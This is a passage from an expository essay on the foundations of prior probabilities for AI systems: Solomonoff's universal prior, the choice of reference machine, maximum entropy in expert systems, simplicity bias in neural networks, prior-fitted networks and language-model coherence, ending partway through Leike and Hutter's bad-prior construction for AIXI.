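ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. A forecaster's total log loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole record, because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply and their logarithms add. The mixture's extra loss relative to hypothesis i is therefore

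−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ μᵢ(x)) = log₂(μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1 / wᵢ) = −log₂ wᵢ.

If the shortest program for a hypothesis is 100 bits long, the universal prior gives the hypothesis a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even with this small weight, the total log loss of a reasoner using the prior will exceed that of the hypothesis by at most 100 bits over the whole future, on any data. If the hypothesis predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, the reasoner can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such forecast adds at least one bit of loss.

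The bound also covers rival priors, since any computable prior is a hypothesis in the mixture. If the program that calculates machine A's forecasts is 200 bits long, a reasoner with the universal prior never falls more than 200 bits behind machine A. The same holds for Jeffreys's prior for a success rate, or any other prior that a short program can calculate. A builder who can accept those losses would not have to choose among these priors.

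Hutter adds that the universal prior can confirm general laws. Machine A gives probability zero to the claim that the device will never fail, however often it has succeeded. Even after 1,000 successes, it assigns a probability of only about 1/2 to the next 1,000 runs all succeeding. The universal prior gives "always 1" a positive weight because a short program prints it, and it also gives positive weight to rates of exactly 1/2 or 1/6. It also reduces the cube factory's problem. A short routine can convert volumes into side lengths, so changing the description can change a hypothesis's weight only by a limited factor.

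The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If the device's true success rate is 0.75, but that hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the dominant rival hypothesis is a rate of 0.5, it takes about 530 runs on average for the two to become equally probable.

The losses can also come at odd moments. After n successes in a row, the universal prior gives failure a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The probability of failure is therefore higher on run 1,048,576, which has low complexity because it equals 2²⁰, than on most runs near it. Hutter admits that this looks strange but doesn't find it completely absurd, since people did expect major software problems on 1 January 2000.

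### Ten zeros, then ones

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language in which we write it. Let U be an ordinary programming language. In U, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, because the second needs a counter. Suppose that, after ten zeros, the universal prior based on U gives a probability of 0.99 to another zero and 0.01 to a one.

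Suppose a machine V runs the same programs as U but flips every output bit after the tenth. V is also universal, because it can produce every sequence that U can. But the short program that prints all zeros on U prints ten zeros and then ones on V. To print all zeros, V needs one of the longer programs that print ten zeros and then ones on U. "Ten zeros, then ones" is therefore the simpler hypothesis on V, and after ten zeros, the prior based on V assigns a probability of 0.99 to the next bit being a one.

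Flipping every bit after the tenth also turns V back into U, so this definition doesn't make V more contrived than U. We can't choose between them by their track records either. If V instead flips only the bits after the millionth, the two priors give the same probability to every record of up to a million bits, then make opposite forecasts for the next bit.

Defenders usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the complexity of every sequence on one machine is within c bits of its complexity on the other. This is because each machine can run the other's programs with an interpreter, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. For U and V, the interpreter is short because it only has to flip the bits back. By the same reasoning as in the loss bound, the loss of a prior based on one machine exceeds that of a prior based on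 the other by at most c bits.

The theorem holds for two fixed machines as the sequence varies. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the sequence instead, the difference between two machines can be as large as we like. For any record of a billion bits, we can design a universal machine that has the record built in and prints it on reading a single 0. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that universal priors eventually make the same predictions, since for any two of them there are sequences on which they don't. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

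The universal prior has a parameter, the reference machine, although Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called his theory of AI based on this prior "parameter-free". According to a theorem that Sterkenburg cites, changing the machine gives exactly the same set of priors as changing the weights in the mixture. A builder who adopts the universal prior to avoid an arbitrary choice of prior therefore has to make an equally arbitrary choice of machine.

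### A pattern for every prior to miss

Even after we choose a machine, we cannot calculate its universal prior. To find M(x), we would have to know which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can identify the programs that run for ever without printing anything more. We can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. But a prediction is the ratio of two such sums, so our estimate of it can move away from the correct value as well as towards it, and we never know how far off it is.

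Programs that stop printing can also make the prior incoherent. The probabilities of the next bit being 0 and being 1 can add up to less than 1, because some weight goes to programs that will print neither. Rescaling the probabilities fixes this, but the rescaled prior is still uncomputable.

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no cleverer design could avoid the difficulty. His target was Carnap's inductive logic, but the argument applies to every computable prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version:

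1. Take any forecasting rule that a computer can carry out.
2. Before each bit, calculate the rule's probabilities for 0 and 1, then choose a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, because the rule is.
4. The rule gives the first n bits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

For machine A, the procedure produces a simple sequence that strictly alternates between success and failure. Before the first run, machine A gives the two results equal probability, and we can break the tie by choosing success. Machine A then gives success a probability of 2/3, so the next result is a failure. This brings the probability back to one half, and we choose success again. Machine A can never learn this pattern. It gives each actual result a probability of one half or less, so it loses at least one bit per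 run for ever, while a program that predicts alternation loses nothing.

The builder could add the alternating program to machine A's prior, but the enlarged prior is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence that it misses. Only an uncomputable prior can give positive probability to every computable sequence.

Nature may produce patterns that no computer could generate, but people can only use computable forecasting methods. A defender of simplicity might therefore settle for doing almost as well as the best of these methods. By the loss bound, a mixture over all computable forecasters would achieve this, but Putnam's argument shows that the mixture is not itself computable, so people cannot use it.

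### Neth's dilemma

One of the two main objections to the universal prior is that the choice of machine is subjective. Defenders answer that priors built on different machines converge. Any two of these machines can run each other's programs, so neither prior gives probability zero to anything the other allows, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. The other main objection is that nobody can calculate the prior. Defenders answer that we can approximate it, for example by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps. Solomonoff thought his prior could serve as a "gold standard" despite being uncomputable.

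In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that a defender can't give both replies. An approximation that a machine can use is computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may rule out a different sequence. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply, and by Nielsen and Stewart's result, at least one of the two approximations must give positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement.

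This can happen with some familiar priors. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given a suitable choice of machine and cut-off. Machines A and C both qualify, but machine A learns from the device's record while machine C's forecast stays at one half.

One reply is to require all approximations to rule out the same sequences. But everyone would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns will not occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that the reasoner's real credences are the uncomputable ones, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical machine could have such credences, and it is hard to see how one could if a computable program determines everything it does.

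The dilemma refutes the claim to universality, but the loss bound still holds because it applies to every mixture, including computable ones. A builder can mix machine A's prior, machine B's, Jeffreys's and the alternating program with a weight of 1/4 each, and the mixture's loss will never exceed that of the best of the four by more than 2 bits. But she can't extend this guarantee to every computable pattern and still have a prior that her machine can use.

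Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can use still needs restrictive assumptions. He thinks the advice to approximate the universal prior amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Adding "and prefer the simple ones" doesn't help much, because any computable prior favours simplicity in some language. Since a record with probability p has a code about −log₂ p bits long, the records a prior makes probable have short descriptions. This holds even for machine C, whose code uses n bits for every record of n runs, so all records of the same length are equally simple.

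He also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor. The loss bound holds for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs, so the universal prior is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis. This seems right, although the weights can't be entirely free. Only finitely many programs are below any given length, so any prior over all programs must give very small weights to all sufficiently long ones. Some preference for short programs is therefore unavoidable in the long run. But a builder could still rank the first billion programs in any order, and most of the practical disagreements would be about that ranking.

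### Can anything single out one machine?

Hutter's own remedy is to put all of scientific knowledge before the data and use the universal prior to predict how this much longer sequence continues. He expects predictions to depend less on the choice of machine, as long as the machines are "reasonable". That condition is essential. Suppose the scientific record is N bits long. A machine that works like an ordinary one but flips every output bit after the Nth gives the record exactly the same probability, then makes the opposite forecast. The record therefore can't rule this machine out, so someone has to judge it unreasonable.

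A second approach is to treat the machine as another unknown. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior over universal machines (a hyperprior) and predicts with a weighted mixture of their universal priors. He proves that the mixtures we can form this way are exactly the universal priors of single machines, so mixing adds no new priors. Young says that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

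A mixture of the priors from U and V, where V flips the bits after the tenth, shows the effect. Both priors give ten zeros the same probability, so seeing ten zeros does not change their weights. With equal weights, the mixture gives another zero a probability of 0.5. If U has nine times the weight of V, the probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. The reasoner expects another zero only if it favoured U before seeing any bits.

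Young's method has an advantage when the data consist of many separate sequences from the same source. Suppose the machines start with equal weights and the eleventh bit is a zero. The weight of U rises to 0.99, and the reasoner starts the next sequence with this weight. If the source's weight in the hyperprior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss bound implies that the reasoner loses at most 100 bits more than the source over the whole data set, which for 10,000 sequences averages at most a hundredth of a bit each. The choice of machine therefore matters less as related sequences accumulate, but it still matters for the first few, and the method is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's.

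People could also agree on one machine by convention. This would make results reproducible, and if they chose the machine before seeing the data, nobody could design it to favour a particular conclusion. Bernardo's reference priors have a similar purpose in scientific reports. But agreement would not by itself give people a reason to trust the prior. Unlike the choice of a unit of length, the choice of machine affects predictions, and changing it from U to V lowers the probability of another zero from 0.99 to 0.01.

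Ebtekar and colleagues argue for using a particular machine because it represents the information a reasoner already has. They replace simplicity with accessibility, measured by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves or produces something. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. The reference machine is a universal computer with access to everything the reasoner has, which they call its "information vantage point". They prove that a method can predict better than the resulting prior only to the extent that the method's code contains additional information about the data.

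Of these proposals, this one comes closest to Jaynes's requirement that the same information should lead to the same prior. It also gives a reason to prefer U to V, since our computers work like U and would need an extra instruction to imitate V. Reasoners whose computers worked like V would have the same reason to prefer V, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that accessibility depends heavily on context. But access to the same files is not quite enough to make two machines agree. If their commands are in different languages, the same file may be easier to reach on one than on the other. The length of an interpreter limits how much their priors can differ, and that length may be small if each machine already has the other's language installed.

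## Where do the priors of actual AI systems come from?

No machine can compute the universal prior, so the builders of working AI systems have used other priors. Some chose a principle, such as maximum entropy, and programmed the system to apply it. Nobody writes down a neural network's prior, which depends on the network's architecture (how its parts are connected) and its training data.

### Filling the gaps in a knowledge base

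An expert system is a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists. Two early ones, MYCIN for diagnosing infections and PROSPECTOR for finding mineral deposits, had their own methods for handling uncertain rules. But Nilsson (1986) noted in *Probabilistic Logic* that many expert systems still relied on ad hoc techniques. One difficulty is that specialists can supply only a few probabilities, while a full distribution over thirty yes-or-no propositions needs one for each of more than a billion combinations of true and false.

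Nilsson generalized logic so that a sentence has a probability instead of being true or false. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of the possible worlds in which the sentence is true. Suppose an expert says that a bearing in the device is worn with probability 0.6, and that the rule "if the bearing is worn, the device will fail" is true with probability 0.8. In logic, such a rule is false only if the bearing is worn and the device works, so that world has probability 0.2. The world in which the bearing is worn and the device fails must then have probability 0.4.

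| Possible world | Fixed by the expert | After maximizing entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Worn, device fails | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worn, device works | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not worn, device fails | 0.4 for this and the next row together | 0.2 |
| Not worn, device works | (see above) | 0.2 |

The expert's figures allow any probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.8. Maximum entropy splits the remaining 0.4 evenly, which gives 0.6. Cheeseman had already used the principle to complete a distribution this way in *A Method of Computing Generalized Bayesian Probability Values for Expert Systems* (1983).

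The completed distribution also implies that a device with a sound bearing fails half the time, which the expert never said and would probably find surprising. A user who sees only the final figure of 0.6 can't tell how much of it came from the expert and how much from the principle.

Nilsson also suggested an approximation that needs less computation. It represents each sentence as a list of ones and zeros showing the worlds in which it is true, then replaces the target sentence's list with the nearest weighted combination of the lists for sentences whose probabilities are known. In the bearing example this also gives 0.6. *A Note on Probabilistic Logic* (McLeish, 1988) gives conditions under which the two methods agree, which can be checked without computing either answer. The methods can also disagree. If two components each work with probability 0.8 and nothing else is known, maximum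 entropy gives 0.64 for both working, while the projection gives 0.55. The second answer is incoherent, because the two failure probabilities add up to only 0.4, so both components must work with probability at least 0.6.

### Hospital patients and random worlds

A knowledge base may also contain statistics about a population, which a system has to turn into credences about individuals. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller) gives the example of a hospital where everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, about 80 percent of the patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and about 25 percent of all patients have blue eyes. Eric is a child with jaundice, and the doctor has to decide how confident to be that he has hepatitis.

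Their random-worlds method applies the principle of indifference to complete descriptions of the hospital:

1. Take a hospital with N patients and list every possible world, meaning every way of deciding which patients have which properties and which of them is Eric.
2. Give all these worlds equal probability.
3. Drop the worlds that contradict the knowledge base.
4. Find the fraction of the remaining worlds in which Eric has hepatitis, and see what this fraction approaches as N grows.

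The answer is 0.8. The method gives a probability of 0.25 that Eric has blue eyes, and 0.2 that he has both blue eyes and hepatitis, since nothing in the knowledge base connects the two. It also ignores that he is a child. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, a companion paper, shows that the method satisfies many of the requirements people had proposed for such reasoning, including that irrelevant information should make no difference. The percentages are approximate because if exactly 80 percent of the patients with jaundice had hepatitis, the number of such patients would have to be a multiple of five.

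The counting argument used for sequences of die rolls leads to maximum entropy here too. The four properties have sixteen combinations, and the hepatitis rule excludes four of them. In a large hospital, nearly all the worlds that fit the knowledge base have proportions close to those with the highest entropy. A program can therefore often find the answer by maximizing entropy over the proportions of the remaining twelve combinations, without counting worlds.

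The connection requires a knowledge base that contains only properties of single individuals. If it also includes a relation between patients, such as "was infected by", Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy has no role. A likely reason is that the number of ways to arrange the relation outweighs the differences in entropy between the properties. With 1,000 patients, four properties amount to 4,000 yes-or-no facts, while a single relation between pairs of patients amounts to a million. The restriction to properties of single individuals is a severe limit for a general reasoner, because much of what it needs to know concerns relations, such as who owns, caused or said what.

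Like machine C, the method cannot learn from individual cases. If the knowledge base contained only the records of a thousand other patients with jaundice, all of whom had hepatitis, and no percentages, the method would still assign a probability of one half to Eric having hepatitis. Someone has to turn the records into a statistic before the method can use them.

### A warning light that changes the odds of a fault

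Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for Bayesian networks, objected that maximum entropy mishandles causal information. For example, a machine must judge whether a device has a fault, and with no information it assigns a probability of 1/2. It then learns that the device's warning light always comes on if there is a fault, and comes on half the time if there isn't. Nobody has looked at the light yet.

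There are now three possible worlds: fault and light on, no fault and light on, no fault and light off. Maximum entropy gives each of them 1/3, which fits what the machine has learned. The probability of a fault has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3 just because the machine read the manual for the light. This is absurd, since the manual describes how faults affect the light, not how common they are. The calculation resembles the one for Judy Benjamin, in which the side of the map she learned more about lost probability. When one effect has two possible causes, maximum entropy can also make the causes depend on each other, although nothing suggests that they do.

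Daniel Hunter replied that the problem comes from how the reasoner encodes the causal information, not from maximum entropy. The reasoner can encode the manual as one fact about what the light would do if there were a fault and another about what it would do if there were none. The first is certain and the second has a probability of 1/2. Neither fact constrains whether there actually is a fault, so maximizing entropy over the two facts and the presence of a fault together leaves the probability of a fault at 1/2.

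This works, but the machine must be told which event is the cause. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) borrows Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why it is so, and argues that a probability distribution contains only the first kind of knowledge. In the paper's example, a sensor turns on a sprinkler in sunny weather, so someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the weather is sunny. But if a gardener turns it on by hand, the running sprinkler is no evidence of sun. Predicting what happens after such an intervention requires knowing which event causes which, and constraints on probabilities leave that out. A builder who uses maximum entropy therefore has to supply causal assumptions as part of the machine's prior information.

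### Drawing a network's parameters at random

A neural network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random. Over many random draws of the parameters, the network computes some functions more often than others, and these frequencies are a prior over functions.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They used a network with ten layers of forty units, large enough to compute any of these functions, and drew its parameters 100 million times from a bell curve centred on zero. They scored a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a row and applying a measure based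 on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method for shortening files.

Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Roughly, the probability of a function f with complexity K(f) was at most

P(f) ≈ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This alone doesn't guarantee that the network usually computes something simple, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each of them has a probability of 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total. If each has 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about a thousand times as probable as those with 20 bits.

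Mingard and colleagues could test whether this difference matters because widening the bell curve weakens the bias toward simplicity in one type of network. With a standard deviation of 1, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network nearly always computed one of them.

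They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings of the parameters for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the test inputs, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. When the target was simple, the network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the other network learned a more complex one. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly.

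Bayes's theorem predicted these results quite well, although the training method, stochastic gradient descent, never mentions it. This method adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the errors on the training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples, so its average posterior should be roughly proportional to

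P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples, so it needs a much higher prior than the correct function to be as probable after training. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by the chance of fitting the examples for groups of functions with the same complexity, and obtained approximately the distribution that the trained networks produced. This suggests that training acts roughly like conditionalizing the prior given by the random parameters.

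The evidence for larger problems is less direct. On two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), widening the bell curve or adding layers also made the networks generalize worse. Nobody can calculate the full prior for problems this large, so Mingard and colleagues rely on the similarity to the small case. They aim to explain why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others, and they say that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases introduced by training.

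Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between the network's prior and the universal prior, because both include every hypothesis and prefer simpler ones exponentially. Sterkenburg finds their result interesting but objects to reading the network's prior as an approximation of the universal one. The network's prior resembles the distribution associated with one popular compression algorithm, but every prior favours short descriptions in some code, so finding a code that fits the network doesn't connect it to a universal standard of simplicity. He would treat the result as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit this bias.

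The complexity measure itself illustrates his objection, because it depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed. A function that returns yes for an irregular-looking half of them becomes very simple if the list puts that half first. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, which suggests that the pattern isn't an accident of one algorithm, but all of these measures reflect what people and their computers find regular. The experimental result doesn't depend on the universal prior. Changing the bias while holding the rest of the network fixed also changed generalization.

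Unlike Sterkenburg, Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. They also describe a trend that makes architecture less important. Earlier programs used hand-designed features. They gave way to networks that assume little more than that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and those have largely given way to networks with even weaker assumptions. As designers build in fewer assumptions, more of the prior has to come from the training data.

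### Writing a generator instead of a prior

Suppose a builder wants a network that predicts whether the device's next run will succeed. She writes a program that draws a success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1, simulates a device with that rate, and records its runs. She generates a million such records and trains the network with log loss to predict each run from the earlier ones.

About 250,000 of the simulated devices succeed in their first three runs, and about 200,000 of these succeed again in the fourth. The network therefore minimizes its average loss by outputting 4/5 after three successes, which is machine A's forecast. If the generator drew θ from the Beta(10,10) distribution instead, the best output would be 13/23, machine B's forecast. The network doesn't receive θ as an input and contains no formula for Bayes's theorem, but a perfectly trained one would give the same forecasts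 as a Bayesian whose prior is the generator's distribution for θ.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states the general result that if the builder draws each task with some probability and then draws a sequence from that task, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture of the tasks weighted by those probabilities. After a network is trained on such sequences, its parameters stay fixed, so it adapts to a new task only through the data in its input. Its forecasts change as the mixture's would.

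Prior-fitted networks use this result deliberately. The best known is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, such as patients' test results and diagnoses. Noah Hollmann and colleagues wrote a program that generates random causal structures and produces a synthetic table from each, then trained a network on millions of these tables. When given a real table with some labels missing, the network predicts them in a single pass without further training. The team reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

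Such a system comes close to what subjective Bayesians ask for, since its designers state their assumptions openly and can change them by editing the generator. Writing a program that produces plausible tables is also easier than writing a formula for the probability of every table. But good performance on real tables shows only that the generator suits the tables in the test. A table with a structure that the generator never produces is outside the prior, so there is no reason to expect the network to handle it well.

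Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to make the generator as general as possible. According to Li and Teng, the group trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal computer, with limits on each program's length and running time. Relaxing these limits while making the networks larger would, in principle, bring the result closer to Solomonoff's predictor. But at any stage the trained network is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there are simple patterns it can never learn.

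### How much a small error in training can cost

The argument so far assumes perfect training. Li and Teng ask what happens if the network only comes close. Let η be the network's extra log loss in bits, compared with the exact mixture, on an average training sequence. They measure errors in a particular task by the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities, added up over the whole sequence. (Giving equal probability to two outcomes when one of them is certain adds 1/2 to this sum.)

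For a task with weight w in the training mixture, the exact predictor's total error is at most ln(1/w). The approximate predictor's error can be as large as about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The next table uses η = 0.01, a hundredth of a bit over an entire sequence.

| Weight of the task in training | Limit on total error, exact predictor | Limit on total error, approximate predictor |
|---|---|---|
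| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 11,000 |

Li and Teng prove that errors of the same order as the last figure can occur, although that figure looks far too pessimistic. For example, a particular sequence of opening bits might appear in only one training sequence in a million. A faulty network predicts perfectly except after this opening, where it guesses at random for the next 10,000 bits. The fault adds at most 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits to the average loss, so the builder would hardly notice it. But in a task that always begins with this opening and is otherwise predictable, the network's total error is 5,000.

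Averaged over tasks in the same proportions as in training, the extra error is at most 0.69η, which is less than 0.01 here. A network can therefore score very well on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare task. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models perform well on average but poorly in unusual cases. This explanation is possible but has not been demonstrated, because the theorems describe how bad a network with a given loss could be, not how bad any actual network is.

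For uses between these extremes, if no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the bound on the extra error is of order log C + Cη. A builder who cares about a rare family of tasks can therefore add examples of it to the training data. If that family makes up a fraction λ of the data, the bound for it is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was originally, but the guarantee for the other tasks becomes weaker.

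The same theorem applies to the choice of reference machine. Suppose the builder trains a network on random programs for one universal computer and someone then tests it on tasks drawn from the universal prior of another. If the interpreters between the two are at most c bits long, no task is more than 4^c times as common in the test as in training. One factor of 2^c comes from the length of the task's own program, and the other from rescaling the two priors so that each adds up to 1. The extra error is then of order

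c + 4^c × η.

For an exact predictor, η is zero and only c remains, which is why defenders of the universal prior find the invariance theorem reassuring. For an approximate predictor, a 10-bit interpreter multiplies η by about a million, and a 100-bit one by more than 10⁶⁰. The bound still doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it is useless at that size. The choice of reference machine could therefore matter much more for a trainable network than for Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

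Because the network is trained on a finite sample, it may also give probability zero to something that could happen but never appeared in its training data. Its expected log loss is then infinite. The squared error stays finite, and Li and Teng show that the part due to sampling shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

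### Does a language model have a prior?

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody wrote a generator for that text, and the nearest equivalent is all the people who wrote the text, together with the training company's decisions about what to include.

In one sense, the model has a prior over texts. Multiplying its successive predictions gives a probability for every possible text, just as multiplying Laplace's predictions gave a probability for every sequence of red and white balls. These probabilities are coherent, and the model conditionalizes on a prompt automatically, because its predictions for what follows are its earlier probabilities conditional on that prompt.

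But an operator wants to know about the device. Suppose he asks whether the next run will succeed, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. In a separate conversation he asks whether the next run will fail, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45. These probabilities are incoherent as credences because they add up to 1.15. They are still consistent as predictions about text, because the two questions are different prompts and the probability axioms don't require any relationship between the answers. The same is true when the model writes out a figure such as "70 percent".

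Researchers can test whether the answers are coherent anyway. For any two claims A and B, a coherent reasoner's credences satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested language models against identities of this kind and found that the models often violated them, in ways that resembled people's systematic errors. The models gave different credences depending on how the question combined the same events.

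Zhu and Griffiths also tried to recover the prior behind a model's answers. They showed a model some data, such as the results of coin tosses, and asked it to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the coin's rate of heads. They then simulated new data using its estimate, asked again, and repeated this many times. If the model is a Bayesian whose estimates are random draws from its posterior, then whenever the true rate comes from its prior and the data come from that rate, its estimate also follows the prior. So once the estimates follow the prior, they continue to do so in later rounds, and under mild conditions a long chain of rounds settles on the prior from any starting point. The method is ingenious, but it assumes that the model updates by Bayes's theorem. If the model doesn't, the chain may still settle on some distribution, but that distribution shouldn't be called a prior.

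Researchers dispute whether models update this way. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict the tosses of biased coins from earlier tosses. The models started with biased expectations, but with enough tosses in the prompt, they updated their predictions broadly as Bayes's theorem requires. The remaining errors came mostly from poor priors rather than poor updating.

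Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied a stricter test in 2024. If the order of the results is irrelevant, a Bayesian should expect its next forecast to equal its current one on average. After three successes, for example, machine A gives another success a probability of 4/5. Its next forecast will be 5/6 if the run succeeds and 4/6 if it fails, and the average of these, weighted by 4/5 and 1/5, is again 4/5. Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of this property in the language models they tested and concluded that the models were not updating as Bayesians. The two results are compatible, because a forecaster can move in the right direction by roughly the right amount and still fail an exact test. Both concern models that newer ones have since replaced, so current models may behave differently.

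We can therefore speak of a language model's prior about a question only to the extent that its answers stay the same when the wording changes and respond to evidence roughly as Bayes's theorem requires. A model may meet this standard for coin tosses but not for the reliability of an unfamiliar device. The operator can check by asking about the first run in twenty different ways. If the answers all fall between 0.78 and 0.82, he can treat 0.8 as the model's credence and compare it with his threshold of 0.75. If they range from 0.5 to 0.9, the model has no single credence, and his decision would depend on which wording he chose.

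## Does an artificial general intelligence need a principled default prior?

A default prior is the one a system uses when nobody has given it specific information about the problem. TabPFN needs a default only for tables. An artificial general intelligence would face many problems that its builders never thought about, and its first forecasts on each would come from its default. People who want that default to be "principled" may be making any of four demands:

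- *Reasons.* The builder can say why the system has this prior and not another.
- *Uniqueness.* No other prior is permissible for a system with the same information.
- *Ignorance.* The prior represents having no information about the question.
- *Support.* The prior gives some probability to every possibility worth taking seriously.

A prior can meet some of these demands and fail others. If machine B's builders derived Beta(10,10) from nine successes and nine failures, they can state their reasons, and the prior gives some probability to every range of success rates. But it doesn't represent ignorance, and builders who started from Jeffreys's prior would have reached Beta(9.5,9.5) from the same record. A uniform prior that a programmer keeps because it is the software's default may represent ignorance, but she has no reason for it. An argument for a principled prior may therefore support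 only one of the four demands.

### A robot with no opinions

In his textbook, Jaynes imagines a robot that reasons about uncertain claims using rules its designers choose. De Finetti could tell a person to use the prior she already has, but the robot has no earlier beliefs, so the same advice doesn't help its builder choose one.

A subjectivist could answer that the builder should install her own beliefs. This is reasonable for a device she knows well, but it works badly for a general system, because she has no opinion about most of the questions it will face, and its users may not share the opinions she does have. A system trained on human text differs somewhat from Jaynes's robot because it already has something like a prior on many questions, although its builder chose the training that produced that prior.

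The robot therefore supports the demand for reasons. It doesn't support uniqueness, because two builders could both have good reasons and choose differently.

A second argument is that other people can inspect a stated principle and reproduce its results. Suppose a machine recommends running the device after three successes, and the device then fails. An investigator who knows that the prior was uniform can recalculate the forecast of 4/5. Publishing the prior would be enough for that, but publishing the principle also lets the investigator work out which prior the machine will use on its next problem. This matters for a general system because nobody can list its priors one at a time. But reproducibility requires only that each builder state a rule and follow it, so an investigator could check both a laboratory that uses uniform priors and one that uses Jeffreys's.

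### A universal prior that stops an agent from learning

The strongest reason to examine a default prior is that a coherent prior can ruin an agent's performance even if it rules nothing out. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior is a universal mixture ξ, which gives positive weight to every computable environment. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards.

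The construction has three steps:

1. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, however bad. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".
3. Give the agent the new prior ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

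The new prior is still universal, because it contains ξ and so gives some weight to everything that ξ gives weight to. But the odds of ν to ξ start at 1 to ε and don't change while the agent follows the policy, because ν and ξ then give the same probability to everything it observes. The agent could distinguish them only by departing from the policy. If it departs, its expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε/(1 + ε), because it expects no reward if ν is true. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above ε.

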